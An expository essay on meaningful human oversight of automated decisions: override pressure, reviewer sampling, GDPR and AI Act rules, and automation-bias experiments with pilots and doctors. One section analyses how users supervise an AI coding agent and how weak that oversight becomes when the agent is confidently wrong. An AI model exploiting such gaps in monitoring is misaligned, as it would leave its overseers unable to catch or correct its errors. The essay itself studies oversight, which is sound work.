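People with formal authority to override a system may not use it if doing so gets them into trouble. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it but rarely did. They had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. The staff handbook explained that the system recorded every change. According to research by Sztandar-Sztanderska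 and Zielenska, cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer also warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

Keeping a record of changes is reasonable, but in Poland advisers might have to explain why they corrected a profile, while they did not have to explain why they accepted a bad one. Asking for a short reason in both cases would reduce that imbalance, but it would take time.

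Targets can have the same effect without any warning. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax and welfare records and sent people notices of supposed debts. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed them without proper review. Staff may put their employer's interests first even without a target. In experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) found that participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were explicit or implicit.

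A low override rate is a reason to investigate, but it proves little by itself, because people rarely need to override a good system. Stronger signs of pressure not to override are a sudden drop in overrides after a warning from management, or reviewers who admit in private that they left a wrong outcome in place.

### Checking a computer that decides better

Even when all five conditions are met, the task may be impossible. Bainbridge argued that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, consider more factors and apply more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge "at some meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. But if the organisation introduced the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good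 enough to identify unacceptable decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

She also cited experiments on vigilance, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log is unreliable because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to ensure that she was supervising the car.

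Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient way. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement begins. In the rent office, the computer might calculate entitlement in five lines, each showing the record it came from, instead of producing a slightly more accurate statistical score. The office would give up some accuracy so that the caseworker could intervene, and it ought to find out how much.

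Having the person judge acceptability at a higher level can also work, if she has a standard that does not require repeating the computer's calculation. For example, a doctor who may be unable to reproduce a model's heparin dose can still see that the patient is bleeding.

The argument is strongest for something like a credit score. A bank clerk cannot tell from an application whether the score is right, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

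It is much weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute. Similarly, a rota for forty nurses may take hours to write, but a ward manager can quickly see whether anyone has a morning shift straight after a night shift. She cannot easily tell whether a better rota exists.

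A person who knows something about particular cases can also improve on a computer that is better on average. Suppose the computer gets 15 of 300 claims wrong, and caseworkers deciding alone would get 30 wrong. Eight of the computer's errors are among ten claims with an unusual feature, such as a protected address. If a caseworker decides only those ten and gets one wrong, the total falls from 15 errors to 8. This works only if she leaves the other 290 to the computer, which makes fewer errors on them than she would.

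Outside control rooms, Bainbridge's premise is often false. Many offices install a computer because it is cheaper or faster, not because their staff were deciding badly. A caseworker in such an office could check the computer's work well if there were less of it.

### Three hundred decisions a day

Suppose the rent office now serves a larger city and makes 300 decisions a day, and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. One reviewer with seven hours a day could review 105 of them, or 35%. To cover all 300, the office would need three reviewers, or one who spent 84 seconds on each decision.

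If 2% of the decisions are wrong, there are six errors a day. How many of them a single reviewer sees depends on how the office chooses her cases. In the table, a risk ranking places 80% of the errors among the top 105 cases and 75% among the top 85. These figures are invented, and a real ranking could do much worse.

| Method | Decisions sent out each day | Errors she reads | Errors sent out unread |
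|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 105 | 300 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| The 105 riskiest | 300 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| The 85 riskiest and 20 others at random | 300 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Slower output, all reviewed | 105 | 2.1 | 0 |

A reviewer can read an error without recognising it, so the office would correct fewer errors than the third column suggests. Corrections also take time. If each takes twenty minutes, fixing two errors leaves her time for ten fewer reviews.

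Random sampling catches the fewest errors, but it gives the office a fair estimate of how many there are. After twenty working days, she would have read 2,100 decisions and seen about 42 errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. Risk-based selection catches more errors, but only the kinds that the ranking can detect. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably detect cases they are unable to handle. For example, a computer that has fetched the payroll record of someone else with the claimant's name may give the claim a very low risk score.

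Mixing the two methods only slightly reduces the number of errors she reads. In this example, setting aside twenty places for random cases lowers it from 4.8 to 4.6 a day. But she would find an error among the supposedly safe claims about once every seven working days, and the office would have some chance of noticing if such errors became more frequent. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recommends adding random cases, because a reviewer who knows that some files are there by chance cannot blindly trust the selection.

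Slower output is the only method in the table that gives every decision a proper review, but it adds 195 claims to the backlog every day. It may be better to give refusals priority, as the smaller office did. If a quarter of the decisions are refusals, the reviewer can read all 75 in five hours, before any are sent, and use the remaining two hours to read 30 of the 225 awards as a rough check.

Before setting any of this up, the office should ask whether reviewing saves work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. If a caseworker can decide a claim herself in five minutes, a four-minute review saves her only one minute.

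### Approving and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent can take dozens of actions for a single request, so approving each one becomes tedious. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Users could approve actions one by one or let the agent proceed without asking. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

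Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets the difference to mean that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, intervening when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

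That is plausible, and it may be sensible for software, since a programmer can run tests and restore an earlier version. But the figures show how often people interrupted, not how often they should have. Someone who stops the agent over the name of a variable but misses a deleted file still counts as an active supervisor. People who disliked the agent's work may also have stopped using it early, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

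Users may also struggle to stay attentive. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, which is longer than Bainbridge thought anyone could usefully watch a display on which little happens. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Supervision therefore depended partly on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, and a user who relies on this is unprotected when the agent is confidently wrong.

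### What the law counts as human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover certain contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises. If a person is meaningfully involved before the decision, it is not solely automated and Article 22 does not prohibit it. If a contract or consent permits a fully automated decision, the individual can demand that a person intervene afterwards.

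The AEPD quotes official guidelines, last revised in February 2018, that rule out fabricated human involvement. A decision still counts as solely automated when someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the meaning of "automated decision" in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay, and lenders use its scores. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's decision depends mainly on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision, according to a paper published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Adding a human sign-off is not enough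 for an organisation to be sure of avoiding Article 22.

Sampling would not solve the rent office's problem either. Even if the reviewer reads her 105 decisions carefully, nobody was involved in the other 195. If any of those were refusals, the office needs another legal basis for them.

Dutch regulators have had to apply the rule to systems that only choose whom to investigate. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that organisations could use automated risk selection without a specific law, provided that they had examined the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassessed it periodically, and had a person meaningfully assess each case. It then asked the Dutch tax office about its practices. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanatory note to the tax office, reports more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest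 from about 1994. The tax office claimed human intervention for more than three quarters of them, reported none for almost 15%, and did not know about the small remainder.

Having no human intervention is not necessarily unlawful, since some selections lead to no significant decision. But the authority told the tax office, the Belastingdienst, to assess whether the claimed intervention was meaningful. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed as one of three serious concerns that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it. Anyone designing such a system therefore has reason to keep records that can show meaningful intervention took place.

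The authorities' guidance is useful for designing a review, but its legal weight varies. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, but it recommends that organisations treat a system as autonomous wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), lists manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and monitoring of override rates among the guidance's requirements.

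Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

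The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22. It generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they inform the person affected and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British law therefore relies more on correcting decisions afterwards, which is of little help to a tenant who has already lost the flat.

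California's SB 947, by contrast, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the worker so. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not rely on it. A violation can bring a civil penalty of $500, and the state's Labor Commissioner can seek reinstatement.

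Early accounts differ on what counts as corroboration. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must provide their own evidence. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written before the governor signed, interprets the bill as allowing them to use either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information. If a faulty time clock has recorded an employee as late, a manager who checks the dismissal against the clock's data will only confirm the mistake. The word "primarily" may cause disputes too, because an employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by arguing that the system was one factor among several.

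### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues argue that UK and EU law focuses on some arrangements of people and computers that may not achieve what lawmakers want. They describe these arrangements using computability theory, the mathematics of what a procedure can compute. In the simplest, the computer produces its output alone and the person only monitors it. In another, the computer reduces the case to one question for the person, whose answer becomes the outcome. In the most complex, the computer can consult the person repeatedly and use the answers as it works.

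In computability theory, procedures that can ask repeated questions can solve problems that procedures limited to a single final question cannot. Similarly, the computer in the rent office could ask the caseworker early on which of two people with the same name is the claimant, instead of leaving her to reject a finished claim. The comparison is limited because the answers in the mathematical version are always right. Chiodo and colleagues also classify the ways such arrangements fail, and warn against making the person a scapegoat for the many failures outside her control.

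Ben Green had already made a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found that, on the available evidence, people are unable to perform the oversight these policies assign them. He also argued that such policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, although others chose the system and set the workload.

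Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. For the rent office, this would mean testing in advance whether reviewers with four minutes per claim actually correct the computer's errors, and dropping the plan if they don't.

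Regulators have accepted much of the criticism but kept the requirement. In its draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens repeats a warning by the researchers Green and Ben Wagner that human intervention can be a band-aid on a broken process, and insists that the organisation remain responsible. The EDPS regards oversight as one of several safeguards, which should complement testing and not compensate for a defective system. Both positions are reasonable, but neither stops an agency from citing its reviewers as a defence, which was Green's complaint.

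No test before launch will find every misplaced comma or protected address. Someone has to deal with the individual case, so institutional approval cannot replace the reviewer. This is consistent with Green's proposal, which would allow human oversight where there is evidence that it works.

A more serious weakness of Green's remedy is that institutions can be as powerless as individual reviewers, as Ofqual's advisory group was. A public review would need the power to reject a system, enough time to examine it and access to the test results, much as a caseworker needs authority, time and information to review a claim. Green's approach still has the advantage that an agency would have to produce its evidence before sending the first refusal, whereas Robodebt ran for three years with employees formally checking the notices.

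## Giving the person instructions and advice

The rent office could also leave its decisions to the caseworkers and have the computer help them. The computer might give a caseworker an instruction about what to do ("refuse this claim") or advice to consider ("the payroll record shows a higher income than the form").

The wording does not reliably show whether a person is getting an instruction or advice. A polite suggestion works as an instruction if she has only ten seconds to act on it, or if, like the Polish job-centre advisers, she has to explain herself only when she departs from it. What she has to answer for afterwards is a better guide. Someone given an instruction has to answer for ignoring it, while someone given advice has to answer for the decision whether or not she took the advice.

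### Why have a person carry out instructions?

Bainbridge thought instructions were inappropriate for an operator who acts only as a transducer, turning a signal into a movement, because the computer could just as well activate a more reliable transducer. If a screen tells an operator to open valve 12 whenever the pressure passes a limit, a motor on valve 12 would do it faster and would never open valve 21 by mistake.

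She similarly complained that written operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so a plant relies on its operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

Her objection holds only if a better device exists and is worth buying. Some tasks need human hands, such as finding a vein in a frightened patient or freeing a stuck valve behind a tank. A motor on a valve that someone turns once in ten years may cost more than it saves. The person may also notice that an instruction is wrong for the situation. A nurse who reads "increase the pump rate" can see that the line has come out of the patient's arm, which is useful as long as she is allowed to refuse.

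Consent is another exception. A computer can remind a nurse to ask whether the patient accepts a blood transfusion, but the nurse is still asking a real question, and the patient may refuse.

Bainbridge's objection does not apply to a responsible decision-maker such as a doctor, because a machine cannot replace her where the law requires a doctor to prescribe. But the law is meant to secure her judgement as well as her signature, which is a reason to give her advice instead of an instruction.

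Bainbridge expected people who follow advice to react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves. For example, a driver who follows spoken directions may make every turn correctly and still be in the wrong lane for the next one. Bainbridge added that people following advice get no practice in being "intelligent", so they may be less able to judge the next piece of advice.

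### Four subjects of advice

Bainbridge took a list of four subjects from D. A. Thompson's 1981 work on how airline crews detect failures. The subjects are underlying causes, relative importance, the alternative actions available, and how to implement those actions. Bainbridge gave no examples, but one hospital emergency can illustrate all four.

A patient on heparin turns pale and confused. Within a minute, one alarm reports falling blood pressure, another reports that the pump's syringe is nearly empty, and the laboratory sends a low potassium result. The computer could advise the doctor on each subject:

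| Subject | Advice | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying cause | The low pressure and a fall in haemoglobin since morning suggest internal bleeding | She treats the wrong illness |
| Relative importance | Deal with the bleeding before the potassium, and leave the syringe | The urgent problem waits |
| Alternative actions | Stop the heparin and watch, or stop it and give the antidote, protamine | She may not think of a third course, such as calling a surgeon |
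| Implementation | Base the protamine dose on the heparin of the last few hours, and inject it slowly | She does the right thing badly |

Advice on implementation is the closest to an instruction, and probably the easiest to accept, because the doctor has already decided what she wants to do. Advice on the cause has the most influence because the other three lines depend on it. If it is wrong and the patient has a severe infection, all four lines will still be consistent with one another, and the doctor could mistake that consistency for confirmation.

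An experiment with pilots suggests that wrong advice does more harm when it recommends an action as well as identifying the problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids for ice forming on an aircraft in flight. One reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Both helped considerably when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

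### When to advise, and how much to say

Giving the advice first saves the doctor time, because she can start from a likely cause. But she may never form a view of her own, and the advice may shift her opinion without her noticing. If she writes down her own judgement first, a disagreement with the computer marks the case as worth a second look. A caseworker with twenty-eight minutes for a refusal has time to do this, but a doctor with a bleeding patient probably doesn't, and may do better with a computer that gives advice only when it detects a mistake.

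The designer also has to choose whether to recommend one option or list several. Manzey and colleagues describe another experiment, on military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most damage when the aid named a single best decision. Listing several options leaves more for the person to decide, but she has to compare them. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, report that programmers who got many code suggestions at once coped by scanning them for familiar keywords and structures. Handling the suggestions was harder still when they appeared in a separate pane from the code. A list of two clearly different treatments is likely to help a doctor more than a list of ten.

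Advice can also come with a confidence level, with reasons, or with neither. A confidence level is useful only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. Reasons are useful if the person can check them faster than she could solve the problem herself. For example, she can check "Haemoglobin has fallen since morning" in a few seconds, but "The pattern resembles earlier cases of bleeding" gives her nothing to look up, even if it sounds convincing.

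### The arithmetic of fallible advice

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the patient is bleeding internally. The doctor alone is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

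They agree on the right answer in 72 cases. In two cases they agree on the wrong one, and nothing prompts a second look. In the other 26 they disagree, and one of them must be right. If p is the chance that the doctor settles a disagreement correctly, the pair's score is 72% + 26% × p.

The doctor and the aid together beat the doctor alone if she settles more than 31% of their disagreements correctly (26p > 8). They beat the aid alone only if she settles more than 69% correctly (26p > 18). If she settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, she would score 85%, which is better than the 80% she scores alone, so an office that only compares its staff with and without the aid could call the aid a success. But she would score 90% if she always deferred to the aid, and 98% if she settled every disagreement correctly.

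The second threshold is high because the disagreements contain eight errors she could correct and 18 right answers she could spoil. To beat the aid, she has to correct more than she spoils. If she corrects five errors and spoils two right answers, the pair scores 93%. If she corrects five and spoils eight, she may well remember the five she corrected, but the pair scores 87%.

This calculation assumes that considering the advice takes no time. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen dropped that assumption in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), a paper from the era of expert systems that went online much later. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user 60%. The user reads the advice, accepts half of it without being able to tell good from bad, and then has less time for the problems where she rejected it, so her accuracy on those falls to 40%.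 Together they are right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone.

Lehner and colleagues concluded that a user who cannot tell when the aid is likely to be wrong should either always accept its advice or always ignore it. Some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. If the user accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, the score rises to 66%, still below the aid's own 70%.

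A better policy is for the user to solve the problems she expects to get right and take the aid's advice on the rest. If she can correctly predict 70% of the time whether she would solve a problem, and the prediction takes no time, the pair scores 74%, more than either alone. A caseworker might follow this policy by deciding ordinary wage claims herself and taking the computer's advice on claims from self-employed people, whose income she finds hard to work out.

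All of this gets worse if the doctor and the aid tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme version of the first example, the aid is right whenever the doctor is. They then disagree in only ten of 100 cases, and the aid is right in all ten, so she can only do harm by overriding it.

Lehner and colleagues calculated that such an overlap lowered their pair's score by about one percentage point. However, their version with overlap also restores the user's accuracy to its full 60%, on average, whereas the earlier example had cut it to 40%. If the 60% applies in both versions, the score falls from 74% without overlap to 67% with it. This larger drop strengthens their conclusion that building aids that imitate human experts may be a mistake. An aid that is slightly less accurate but makes different mistakes could be the better adviser.

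### Following wrong advice and missing what it leaves out

To measure how well people settle these disagreements, psychologists have given them an aid that is usually right and made it fail. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguished two kinds of human error. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error when she follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it.

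Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simple simulated flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a program that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the program could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map never were.

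Across 100 events, the program failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students without the program missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the program also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the gauge or map that contradicted the program was on the same screen.

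Even so, the students with the program did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the program got right and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable program, the gains and losses would have cancelled out when it got about one event in five wrong. This estimate is rough, because people might be more careful with a program that fails so often. It also counts every event equally, whereas in a real cockpit one missed warning can matter more than many routine button presses.

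Manzey and colleagues used a more demanding task and better-trained participants. They taught 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, in which valves leaked or jammed and sensors failed. One group of 14 diagnosed and managed the faults unaided. The other three groups each had a different aid. One aid gave a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The researchers warned all three groups that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

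After 18 correct diagnoses in the main experiment, the aid gave a wrong one:

| Group | Wrong diagnoses on that fault |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | 5 of 14 |

Students who used the aids diagnosed almost all of the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group, and managed them better. The differences between the three aids in the table are too small to mean anything with 14 people in each group, so the result doesn't refute the icing experiment, where the fuller aid did more harm.

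The third group did show signs of checking less. These students accepted a diagnosis after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 in the other two groups, although all three groups saw the same diagnoses. On the hardest faults, they more often skipped the test actions that would have distinguished two similar causes.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error.

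Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had skipped part of the check. Four had looked at everything but could not correctly say what they had seen, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. The remaining student knew that what they had seen contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway.

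The numbers are small, but they suggest that counting clicks is a poor way to audit human intervention. A log can prove that a caseworker opened the payroll record, but not that she took in the income figure. The time she spent on it may be better evidence, since the students who caught the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit.

### Doctors who consult language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give advice on all four of Thompson's subjects in a few fluent paragraphs. Simkute and colleagues argue that such tools move people from producing work to evaluating it, often with less understanding of the situation than if they had done the work themselves. Some programmers compared working with an early coding assistant to proofreading. In one comparison with ordinary autocomplete, programmers using the assistant more often failed to finish their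 tasks, and were no faster when they did finish.

In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 had very little effect on doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, and that those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. The difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group.

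Doctors using GPT-4 did about as well as doctors working alone and much worse than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is an old model now, but this pattern fits the arithmetic. Automation bias does not explain it, since doctors who had simply copied GPT-4 would have scored higher. The doctors must have ignored, overlooked or failed to ask for a lot of correct advice.

The following year, researchers tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half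 of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

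The trial compared wrong advice with good advice but had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors given altered recommendations would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes another simulation that did include an unaided baseline. In that study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review reports that correct support made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

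Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, gives figures from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

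Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it should be in a working hospital, and it is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Doctors may become suspicious if they see several errors in an hour, but stop checking if they see only one a month. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases. In these, someone has already gathered the information, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask more questions.

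*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign of doctors copying the chatbot. The trial compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper presents this as compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's output. The result is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also does not show how the doctors would have handled a wrong assessment.

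### Which remedies work

Judging first is the remedy that follows most naturally from the arithmetic, because it reveals where the person and the aid disagree. None of the experiments above required it. The spacecraft study gives some indirect support, since 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the critical fault correctly. If the other students had written down their own diagnosis first, most of them would probably have had a right answer to compare with the aid's wrong one. They would also have lost much of the time the aid saved them.

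Even if the doctor judges first, she still needs a way to find out who is right, such as another test, when there is a disagreement. She is wrong in 18 of her 26 disagreements, so if writing down an answer makes her defend it, her score drops back towards 80%.

Explanations of automated advice have a mixed record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is unsurprising if the explanation comes from the same process as the mistake. For example, a model that has misread a scan can describe in detail a tumour that isn't there. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which suggests that a link to the original record may help more than further explanation.

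Training works better when it is specific. Skitka tested several remedies at once on 144 students, who did the same flying task as before, either alone or in pairs. One group was told they could verify the program's directives, another that they had to, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

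Students who received the lesson about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, against 3.84 with the ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify did not significantly reduce this number, and neither did the word on the screen. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because students can check a directive when it appears but have no cue to check for a missing one.

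Seeing the aid fail seems to work better than being warned that it might. In the second spacecraft experiment, half of the students saw the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. The students who saw the early failure slowly regained trust over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything.

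Bainbridge warned against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planting one failure in training looks like a reasonable compromise, although the experiment lasted hours and an office would need the effect to last for months. The rent office could include a few wrong recommendations in its training cases and tell caseworkers afterwards which of these they had accepted.

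The evidence on accountability is thinner. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the program let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they reported this feeling in a questionnaire after the task, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about. Many organisations add a second person in the hope of making a decision more responsible, but doing so had no effect in the later experiment. Skitka had mentioned beforehand that people often make less effort in a group. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the experiment barely tested the effect of an attentive colleague.

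What decision-makers are held accountable for probably matters more than who is held accountable. Unlike the Polish advisers, a caseworker has a reason to read the payroll record properly if her manager checks a sample of her decisions for accuracy, whether or not she followed the computer.

The most promising recent result comes from telling people which advice to doubt. Lehner and colleagues had suggested that an aid should flag when a user should probably ignore it, for instance when much of the data is missing. In the doctor's example, suppose a warning light comes on in six of the eight disagreements where the aid is wrong, and in three of the 18 where it is right. If she trusts herself when the light is on and the aid when it is off, she settles 21 of the 26 disagreements correctly, and the pair scores 93%.

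*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of something similar. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

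The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have been easier for the light to flag than real ones. Three other models are likely to detect an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer. They may be much worse at detecting one that ChatGPT makes itself, if they learned from similar text and would make the same mistake. The light would then be green, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it might check less carefully than she would have without it.

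## Preventing and correcting the person's errors

A computer can advise a doctor whether or not she has made a mistake, or it can stay silent until it detects one. The second approach gives her much less to read, but the designer has to decide what counts as a mistake and how forcefully the computer should respond.

### From feedback to automatic correction

Bainbridge wrote that machines can counteract human error with anything from simple hardware interlocks to complex computation during the process. A heparin order can illustrate six means, from the gentlest to the most forceful:

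| Means | For a heparin order | If the computer is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The screen shows the dose per kilogram as the doctor types | She sees an odd figure and moves on |
| Warning | A message reports a high dose, but the order goes through | She loses a few seconds, or changes a correct dose |
| Demand for confirmation | She must acknowledge the message before continuing | She loses more time, and may learn to click without reading |
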